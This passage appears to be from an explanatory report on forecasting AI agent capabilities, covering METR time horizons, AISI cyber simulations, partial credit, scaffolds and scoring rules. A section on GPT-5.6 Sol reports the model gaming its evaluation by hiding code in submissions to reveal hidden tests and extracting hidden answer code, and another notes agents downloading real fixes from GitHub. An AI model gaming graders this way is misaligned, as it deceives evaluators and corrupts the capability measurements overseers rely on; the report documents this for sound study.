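The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole simulation, so the run covered 69% of the steps but only 43% of the estimated expert time.

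These results were soon out of date. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs of the 32-step simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens. A straight line through the earlier averages for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 would have reached 32 steps in about early 2030. The comparison is a little unfair, because the new model had ten times as many tokens and an agent can complete some runs before its average reaches 32. But it shows that a forecaster can have a steady trend in partial progress and still be badly wrong about when agents will start completing the task.

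Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 at the same budget. If three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven averaged only about 18, so most of the gain over the older model came from the runs that finished. The reason may be that a few difficult steps were holding agents back and the later ones were easier.

Earlier results on the 7-step simulation gave even less indication that a model would soon complete it. The most recent models in the original study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got beyond 3, and the April version of Mythos Preview did not complete it either. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of the same model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the 32-step simulation in 6 of 10. Step counts rose on the longer simulation while pass-or-fail scores were still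 zero, but two simulations provide little evidence of how well step counts predict completion.

### When progress and completion come apart

Partial credit is a poor guide to completion if one stage is much harder than the rest. Suppose a task has ten stages with equal credit, and the agent always fails one of them. If its success rate on each of the other nine improves from 60% to 90%, its average partial credit rises from 54% to 81%, but its chance of completing the task stays at zero. If all ten stages were equally hard and independent, the same rise in partial credit would raise its chance of completing the task from 0.2% to 12%.

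*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps between the share of local goals that agents completed and the share of whole tasks whose requirements they met. Its 1,050 generated business tasks are set in seven simulated workplaces and come in five sizes, from 64,000 to a million tokens of tool calls and results in a reference solution. On finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.7% of local goals at the smallest size and 85.8% at the largest, while its success rate on whole tasks fell from 66.7% to zero.

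The same pattern held across all the models and workplaces, though less strongly. Among runs that completed at least 80% of their local goals, 92.1% succeeded as a whole on the smallest tasks, but only 65.7% did on the largest. One reason is that a result can be correct by itself and still be unusable later. In the social media tasks, some results matched the output of a working script, but the next operation rejected them, for example because they used the wrong historical source. The share of matching results that were rejected rose from 3.4% on the smallest tasks to 16.5% on the largest.

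The same partial score can also correspond to different whole-task completion rates for different models, so ranking models by partial credit can put them in the wrong order for whole-task completion. On the largest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34.1% of local goals on average and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 21.3%, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.9% of whole tasks, compared with 8.1% for Gemini.

Completion can also rise with little change in partial credit. Liu and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent made an error within the number of tool calls allowed by the reference solution, and compared results at that point with results after some extra calls. On the largest tasks, the extra calls raised the share of local goals completed from 51.2% to 56.9% and the success rate from 5.3% to 27.4%, so many of these agents had apparently been close to finishing.

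On computer-use tasks, agents' partial scores are also much higher than their completion rates. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, with an average of 27 checks per task. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them and earned an average partial score of 54.8%. If it had passed each check independently 54.8% of the time, it would almost never have completed a task, so the checks it passed must have been concentrated in some tasks. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high.

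Forecasters could use tasks that no agent has yet solved to test whether partial credit predicts completion. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 tested 15 models on 77 tasks, 24 of which no model solved. At least one model earned a reward above 0.2 on 15 of those 24 tasks, and none did on the other nine. If partial credit predicts completion, later models should solve tasks from the group of 15 first.

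## Few long tasks, and uncertain measures of their length

Much of the evidence about agents on long tasks comes from small samples. For example, Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 24 tasks that no model solved, so a comparison between 15 of them and the other nine could easily be wrong by chance. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score will typically be off by about 2 percentage points on 500 independent tasks and by about 11 on 20, according to the formula √(0.25/N), where N is the number of tasks. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so ten successes on 20 tasks are consistent with any true success rate from about 28% to 72%.

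The effect on a time horizon can be larger than those percentages suggest. Rearranging the logistic success curve gives

h = t × (S/(1 − S))^(1/b)

where S is the success rate on tasks of human time t. Suppose an agent passes half of 20 eight-hour tasks, so its horizon appears to be eight hours. With b = 0.8, a true success rate of 61% would mean a horizon of 14 hours, and a true rate of 39% would mean 4.6 hours. With 500 tasks, the same calculation gives a range of about 7.2 to 8.9 hours. A real fit also uses results on tasks of other lengths, which narrows the range if the curve has the right shape.

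### Tasks that resemble each other

These figures assume that all results are independent, but repeated runs of the same task aren't. METR found that GPT-5, near its horizon, always passed a third of the tasks and always failed another third. If it has a 50% chance on each of the rest, six runs on each of 20 such tasks would measure its success rate with a typical error of about 9.5 points. The error would be 4.6 points if the 120 results were independent, and 11 points if each task were run only once. Even with unlimited runs it would stay above 9, because the main uncertainty is about which 20 tasks were chosen for the test.

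Results on tasks from the same family tend to be correlated. If an agent can train one kind of classifier, it can probably train a slightly different one. When each pair of results has a correlation of ρ, m results give about as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. A family of 20 tasks with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gives about as much information as two unrelated tasks.

METR groups its tasks into families of one to 20. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four single-task families. This is a compromise between counting all 16 tasks in full and counting the family as one task.

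METR calculates its 95% intervals with a *bootstrap*. A program draws task families at random from the collection, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits the success curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. This accounts for chance in which tasks the collection includes, but not for errors in the human times or the assumed shape of the curve.

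### METR's 228 tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks in 79 families. Of these, 66 are the one-step items that take people seconds. HCAST, METR's set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, supplies 157, and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, supplies five.

For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

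These people are new to the code they work on, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. To use a horizon to predict success on its own work, a company would need to estimate how long the work would take a newcomer, which may be much longer than it would take staff who already know the project.

METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because nobody succeeded or nobody tried, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. Those tasks are mostly the ones that matter for forecasting today's agents. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, 26 (84%) have no measured times, compared with roughly a fifth of the shorter tasks. Only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and an agent that passed three of five independent tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

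The intervals for strong agents are correspondingly wide. An early interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. No task in the collection takes longer than 30 hours, so the part of that interval above 30 hours comes from extending the curve. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

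Adding long tasks makes the estimates less uncertain. Before January 2026 the collection had 170 tasks, 14 of which took eight hours or more. Using that collection, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, with an upper limit 4.4 times as high. With the new version, which has 31 tasks of that length, the estimate was 320 minutes and the upper limit was 2.3 times as high.

The same revision changed some estimates a lot. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to luck in the new runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A forecaster who mixed estimates from before and after the revision could easily mistake a change like GPT-5's 55% increase for progress.

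### What another long task costs

Before a task can be used to test agents, someone has to write it, build its environment and make a program that grades the result. The task may still need repairs after that. When METR revised its collection, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definition or recorded human completion time of 53 others. Common problems were confusing instructions, grading errors, and loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work.

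Timing people adds an expense that grows with the length of the task. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it for tasks of eight hours or more would require about 124 tasks instead of 31. Four attempts at each of the 93 new tasks would take nearly 3,000 hours of skilled work, even if every task took only the minimum eight hours. Four attempts at a single month-long task would take four months of someone's time, and several might fail.

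The runs themselves are cheaper, but at the $397 per run that Li and colleagues estimated for GPT-6 Astra, six runs on each of the 124 tasks would still cost about $295,000 for one model. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs.

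Thomas Kwa, first author of the original time horizon paper, acknowledges in METR's note on the limitations of time horizons that the team did the minimum work needed for a sufficiently robust result because writing and timing tasks were both so expensive. He considered a small collection of tasks adequate for the original purpose, but a growing problem as agents approached the limit of what it could measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated".

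### The same runs, analysed differently

Because there are so few long tasks, a strong agent's horizon also depends on decisions that analysts make after the runs. In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR tested many of these decisions in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, partly because METR had just found a mistake in one of them.

The mistake concerned a penalty that METR's program applied to steep success curves when fitting them to the data. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow. Shallower curves gave strong agents longer 50% horizons, as they did with the odd failures on short tasks described earlier. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 50% horizons of earlier models changed less, although the penalty had distorted some of their 80% horizons more.

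Barry then tried other reasonable curves, including the Weibull and several that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of curve because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the collection.

A handful of tasks made an even larger difference. About 15% of the collection is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out the public tasks usually changed a model's 50% horizon by 5% to 10%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that reduction came from leaving out RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run of one RE-Bench task that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. It also passed three others in 86% to 100% of runs, compared with 25% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5.

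When tasks are public, a developer may have trained on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Claude Opus 4.6 also seems particularly good at improving program performance, which is what RE-Bench mostly tests. Barry therefore regards the 40% drop as an example of how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The next table collects estimates for this one model. The last two rows correct for errors in the human times, as described below.

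| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit, after removing the penalty | 12 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| All tasks, corrected for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The lowest of these four estimates is less than half the highest, though all use the same model and runs. Most of the alternatives Barry tried gave lower 50% horizons than the standard analysis, so their errors may not cancel out. But the published interval is wider than the range of estimates in the table, and Barry concludes that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

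### Errors in the human times

Barry estimated the errors in human times from tasks that several people had completed, and from tasks with both an expert estimate and a measured time. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the true time, and about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimates at 16 hours might therefore take anywhere from four to 64 hours. Averaging four successful attempts should bring 80% of measured times within a factor of about 1.6.

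The longest tasks in any collection are likely to include many whose length was overestimated, so random errors don't simply cancel out there. Suppose ten tasks all take eight hours, but the estimates range from four hours to 16. An agent that completes the tasks with the highest estimates will seem able to do 16 hours' work when it can only do eight. Such overestimates raise the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. Errors in human times also make the fitted curve shallower, which tends to lower 80% horizons.

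As a test, Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons remained above eight hours, so badly overestimating the length of a few long tasks cannot explain the whole result.

A second test, called SIMEX, estimates the effect of errors by adding more of them. Barry created 200 artificial copies of the data at each of several levels of extra error, measured how the horizon changed as the errors grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave the lower figures in the table and brought the different curves closer together. With all tasks included, the four curves that worked with this method put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

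The correction is an extrapolation, and Barry warns against relying on its exact size. Adding about as much error as the data already contain had no effect on the horizon in some simulations and raised it by 150% in others. The true correction for the leading models could be from nothing to a 60% reduction.

Discarding failed attempts creates an error in the opposite direction. If three people finish a task in four, five and six hours, and two others give up after ten, METR would record 4.9 hours, although the task would probably take a typical person longer. Kwa explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so counting every failure as evidence of a longer task would also be wrong.

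*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the intervals by 14%, a small effect compared with that of having so few tasks. A systematic error would matter far more. If the people METR hired were all slower or all faster than they should have been, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

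If every human time were wrong by the same factor, comparisons between agents would still hold, because all their horizons would change together. Errors confined to long tasks are worse because they affect strong agents and barely affect weak ones. Such errors are a real possibility, since most of METR's long tasks have estimated times while most of its short ones have measured times. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. Testing this would require data that METR has not released.

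### Is a longer task a harder one?

Human times, even if measured perfectly, would help forecast agents' performance only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of all 26 models, then comparing it with the task's human time.

Their preferred statistical model resembles the formula of Ho and colleagues, with an ability for every AI model and a difficulty for every task. A flexible curve relates a task's expected difficulty to the time it takes humans, but the task can be harder or easier than expected because of its family and its own quirks. The statistical model also allows for repeated runs of a task to agree more often than independent runs would, so six identical results count as less evidence than six independent ones.

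The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, mentioned earlier, appeared in this comparison. Human time was a poor predictor of which tasks within that range were harder for the models, although it was a good predictor over METR's whole range, from seconds to 30 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the extra flexibility was useful by dividing the 79 families into five groups, fitting the model to four and predicting results in the fifth. They repeated this until every group had been left out. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, varying both the measure of error and the weight given to large families. On all 12 scores, their model and a simpler version with the same kind of flexible curve both did better than a logistic curve with a common steepness.

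This is good evidence that difficulty does not rise evenly with the logarithm of human time. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The different curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so the choice of curve changes little for them. For most individual models, the intervals were too wide to show which predictions were better.

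Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores, once put on a suitable scale, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's figures agreed with these scores more closely than with the horizons from the new model. It may therefore be better to read METR's horizons as scores for general ability at software tasks, expressed in hours, than as the literal task length at which success falls to 50%. A forecaster could still use them to rank agents or predict results on similar tasks, but it would be risky to assume that an agent with a four-hour horizon will succeed at half of four-hour tasks.

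Outside METR's collection, the link between human time and difficulty can be much weaker. Kwa cites SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price ought to reflect the hours a job takes, and Kwa does not know why the correlation is missing. METR also found only a weak link between human time and difficulty on video-understanding tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On computer tasks that depend on vision, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. People read screens easily, so this difficulty adds almost nothing to the human time.

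Nguyen and Fithian's test covers only part of the problem. They assume that the tasks represent real work, that one number is enough to describe each task's difficulty and one to describe each agent's ability, and that an hour of human work means the same thing in every task.

### The 80% horizon

An 80% horizon can refer to typical tasks or to the average over all tasks, and the two can give very different numbers. Suppose half the tasks of every length are as hard for an agent as typical tasks five times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks a fifth as long. If the agent's success on typical tasks follows a logistic curve with a horizon of four hours and b = 1.5, it succeeds 80% of the time on a typical task of about 95 minutes. But its average success rate over easy and hard tasks reaches 80% only at about 36 minutes. At that length, it still fails about 40% of its runs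 on the hard tasks, and the easy tasks can barely raise the average further because it almost always passes them. The 50% horizon is four hours by either definition.

In a February 2026 reanalysis, Moss estimated that the real differences are about this large. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard for the models as a typical task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but less than one minute for the average over all tasks. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR had reported something close to the horizon for typical tasks, and that users should care about the average because they can't know in advance whether a task will be typical.

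People who work on METR's estimates replied that its method comes closer to the average. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the hard tasks of each length already lower the curve and make it shallower. Moss conceded that METR's figure was not the typical version, but doubted that a simple logistic curve could capture the average without modelling the differences explicitly.

Those who replied also disputed the size of the differences. Moss had treated all human times as exact, so a task that takes eight hours but that an expert estimated at two would look unusually hard for its length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model that handled measured and estimated times separately. It gave recent leading AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's estimates.

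One correction therefore makes the 80% horizon many times shorter, and another makes it about twice as long. METR's logistic curve also has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the top and the middle of the data separately. A forecaster who needs to know when an agent will be 80% reliable should allow for the estimated horizon being several times too long or too short.

### What METR claims for its estimates

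METR describes these limits more bluntly than some of its critics do. It estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models all attempt the same tasks, but he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. He defends the estimated rate of improvement over several orders of magnitude but puts much less weight on any single model's horizon.

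He also doubts that anyone can estimate 99% horizons with the current set of tasks. An estimate would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If grading errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Much of the public criticism concerns what readers infer from the estimates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Kwa rejects the inference that an agent with a horizon of a given number of hours can take over all work shorter than that. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, and a person may need longer to repair an agent's failure on a complicated task than on a simple one.

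Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier work that people do in their jobs, because a program must be able to mark each result as a success or a failure. Kwa largely agrees. Developers can train their models on any task that a program can grade, so METR would need to make its tasks more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid overestimating performance on real work. METR also tends to write tasks that current models fail but might pass within a year or two, which could favour some kinds of difficulty over others. Adding more tasks of the same kind would reduce sampling error but would not remove this kind of bias.

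### Longer tasks since September 2026

METR has since begun to replace the collection of tasks behind all these estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's new measurements and includes appendices on estimating difficulty and diagnosing problems with time horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original collection, as well as more open-ended tasks.

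Longer tasks should make it possible to measure horizons that were too long for the old collection. But how long the new tasks take humans will still be uncertain if their lengths are again mostly estimates. An expert whose estimate for a 16-hour task is off by a factor of four could be at least as far off for a task that takes months, and far fewer people will ever be paid to complete such a long task to check the estimate.

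Asking an agent to recreate an existing program is a cheaper way to build a long task, because the original supplies the right answers. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark built this way. Agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including recreating a 16,000-line program. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses the same idea for 30 of its tasks. But such tasks resemble one another, and the agent always has a working example to copy, so 30 of them may be worth far fewer than 30 independent tasks for predicting success on a project that nobody has done before.

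The open-ended tasks in METR's update are closer to the work that automatic grading leaves out, but people have to judge the results. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Each additional run of these tasks may require an expert's time, which makes it harder to collect enough results for a precise success rate.

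## How tools, run time and scoring rules change an agent's score

An agent's score depends not only on the model and the tasks, but also on the scaffold, how much time and how many tokens the agent may use, and what counts as a success. A forecaster would need to know these details even with plenty of long tasks and exact measurements of how long they take humans. If a forecast doesn't specify them, two testers could check it on the same tasks and disagree about whether it came true.

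*Elicitation* is the work testers do on the scaffold, prompts and computation to get a model's best performance. METR first tries each new model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent on a separate, larger set of tasks to measure the time horizon. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or poor elicitation, and some forecasters make separate forecasts for low and high elicitation.

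### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model with two scaffolds, published on the same day in September 2026. The best score was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with the other.

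The Standard scaffold gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
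|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the Standard scaffold and less than one point with the adapter, which had almost no room left to improve. A forecaster who measured the benefit of extra reasoning with one scaffold would have been badly wrong about the other. The adapter runs also cost less, at $17,000 to $24,000 per setting compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs.

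OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely explanation, based on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, and it reports only the combined effect of the two changes. But ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself and found a large effect in the same direction.

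Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra had used the adapter and Sol the Standard scaffold. When both used the Standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, but anyone who extended a trend through 7.8% and 99.9% would credit the new model with an improvement that an older model could partly have had by using the adapter.

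ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the Standard scaffold, where all models run under identical conditions, and the adapter, where a model uses the tools its developer designed for it. A company choosing a product would probably care more about the adapter score, while a forecaster comparing developers would probably prefer the Standard one.

### How much the scaffold usually matters

Large gaps also appear in software engineering. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks: 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. It also cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified.

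However, most comparisons of this kind run each combination of model and scaffold only once, so some of the difference may be luck. To measure how much, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, repeated runs of the same combinations. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified with three scaffolds: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Repeating the run with the same scaffold also changed 13%.

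Four of the models also attempted another 445 tasks, enough to put bounds on small differences between scaffolds. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, the 90% interval for the difference in score lay entirely within five points of zero. The other four all involved OpenCode and the two Qwen models. A scaffold's advantage with one model is poor evidence of how it will compare with another model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it does not continue a response that has hit the output limit, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

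In a February comparison, METR (2026) found no clear benefit from replacing its simple scaffold with the model developers' own products. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. One possible reason is that people usually supervise these products while they run. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

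The scaffold can affect token use more than it affects the score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three open-weight models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. The share for models is probably low partly because the test included only three. Although the scaffold explained little of the variation in outcomes, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 1.3 million with another. A tight token limit could make that difference affect the score, so a forecast should specify both the scaffold and the token limit.

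These results are compatible with the very large gap on ARC-AGI-3. Complete, well-tested scaffolds seem to give similar scores on familiar coding tasks, while a scaffold that lacks something the model relies on can greatly lower the model's score. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

### Ranking models or ranking agents

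A forecaster may want to know which model will do best with any reasonable scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined how well 22 agent benchmarks support such rankings. They scored reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means the measured differences would persist under new but similar conditions. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves.

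Their formula shows why adding tasks often fails to help. For n tasks and k scaffolds, it is

reliability = V / (V + T/n + S/k + E/(nk))

where V is the variance between models' underlying abilities, T is the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, S is the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is everything else. Suppose V, T and S are all 1, and E is 3.3. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, reliability is 0.48. An infinite number of tasks would raise it only to 0.50, because S/k stays the same. Testing the original 50 tasks with a second scaffold would raise it to 0.64.

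Hardy and colleagues estimate that, with the scaffolds in their data, adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 for rankings across many kinds of work. The exact figures are uncertain because nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each. Those nine also cover web browsing and customer service, which may be why the scaffold seems to matter more here than in Liu and Han's coding tests. Researchers can also estimate separate ability scores for models and scaffolds.

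### Three horizons from the same runs

Scoring rules can affect an agent's score even more than the scaffold does. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different time horizons from one set of runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
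| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold.

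An agent's horizon depends on how the tester scores cheating. Suppose an agent makes 20 runs on 16-hour tasks, with six honest successes, eight honest failures and six runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts the cheating runs as failures, 43% if the tester leaves them out, and 60% if the tester counts them as successes. With the logistic curve from earlier and a steepness of 0.8, those rates correspond to horizons of about 5.5, 11 and 27 hours. The differences were larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, because most of the usable evidence about its performance on very long tasks came from runs in which it had cheated or might have.

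Each way of scoring a run in which the agent cheated has a drawback. The agent may have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success measures how well the agent can satisfy a grading program, which may have little to do with useful work. Leaving the run out would be reasonable if the agent cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve, but nobody knows whether it does. Excluding these runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

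METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores, shared by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR also believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Forecasting GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon would therefore have required predicting its behaviour under a particular set of instructions, as well as its programming skill.

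Access to tools can change what a score measures. In early runs, Liu and Han let agents use the web, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs the agent downloaded the project's real fix from GitHub. A high score would mostly have shown that the agent could find the answer, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

### How scores grow during a run

Extra computation helps on some tests and not on others. AISI's agents kept completing more steps of a simulated attack as their token budgets grew, but when METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, its time horizon barely changed. To forecast an agent's score at a longer time limit, forecasters therefore need to estimate how quickly that agent improves with more time on that kind of task.

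In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make such estimates for 71 research and engineering tasks from two benchmarks, AutoLab and EdgeBench. The tasks fall into ten categories, such as optimising computer systems, writing formal proofs and building game-playing programs. Agents using ten model versions attempted the tasks, with four or five models in each category. The score at any moment is the best verified result so far, so it never falls.

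The researchers first described each model by its results on 29 outside benchmarks, estimating some missing scores. They reduced these results to five principal components, using a reference set that excluded the ten models. The first component is close to general ability. The second separates models that are good at carrying out tasks with tools from those that are good at knowledge and reasoning.

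For each category, they then predicted the average score with

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A + Bg)))

where A sets the model's score at the first checkpoint and B sets its growth. The variable g measures the logarithm of elapsed time, scaled to run from 0 at the first checkpoint to 1 at the end. A and B each come from a weighted sum of the same five components:

A = a + w₁z₁ + … + w₅z₅

B = b + v₁z₁ + … + v₅z₅

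Here z₁ to z₅ are the model's five component scores. Each category has its own constants a and b and weights w and v, which are the same for every model in that category. Because w and v are separate, a strength that helps a model start well may not help it keep improving.

If two hypothetical models both score 50% after a fifth of the allowed time, A is 0 for both. If B is 0.2 for one and 1 for the other, they will finish at 55% and 73%. For the faster-growing model, each doubling of time multiplies the odds of the score (the score divided by its distance from 100%) by about 1.54. A similar but smaller gap appeared in the systems optimisation tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 both scored about 51% at the first checkpoint, but Gemini finished at 60.5% and GLM at 63.5%.

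### How good the forecasts were

Zheng and colleagues fitted the curves to early checkpoints and tested them on later ones. For AutoLab, they used scores at 20%, 40% and 60% of the time limit to predict those at 80% and 100%. For EdgeBench, they used scores from the first eight hours to predict those at ten and twelve hours. The errors below are averages over the ten categories.

| Forecasting method | Error in points |
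|---|---|
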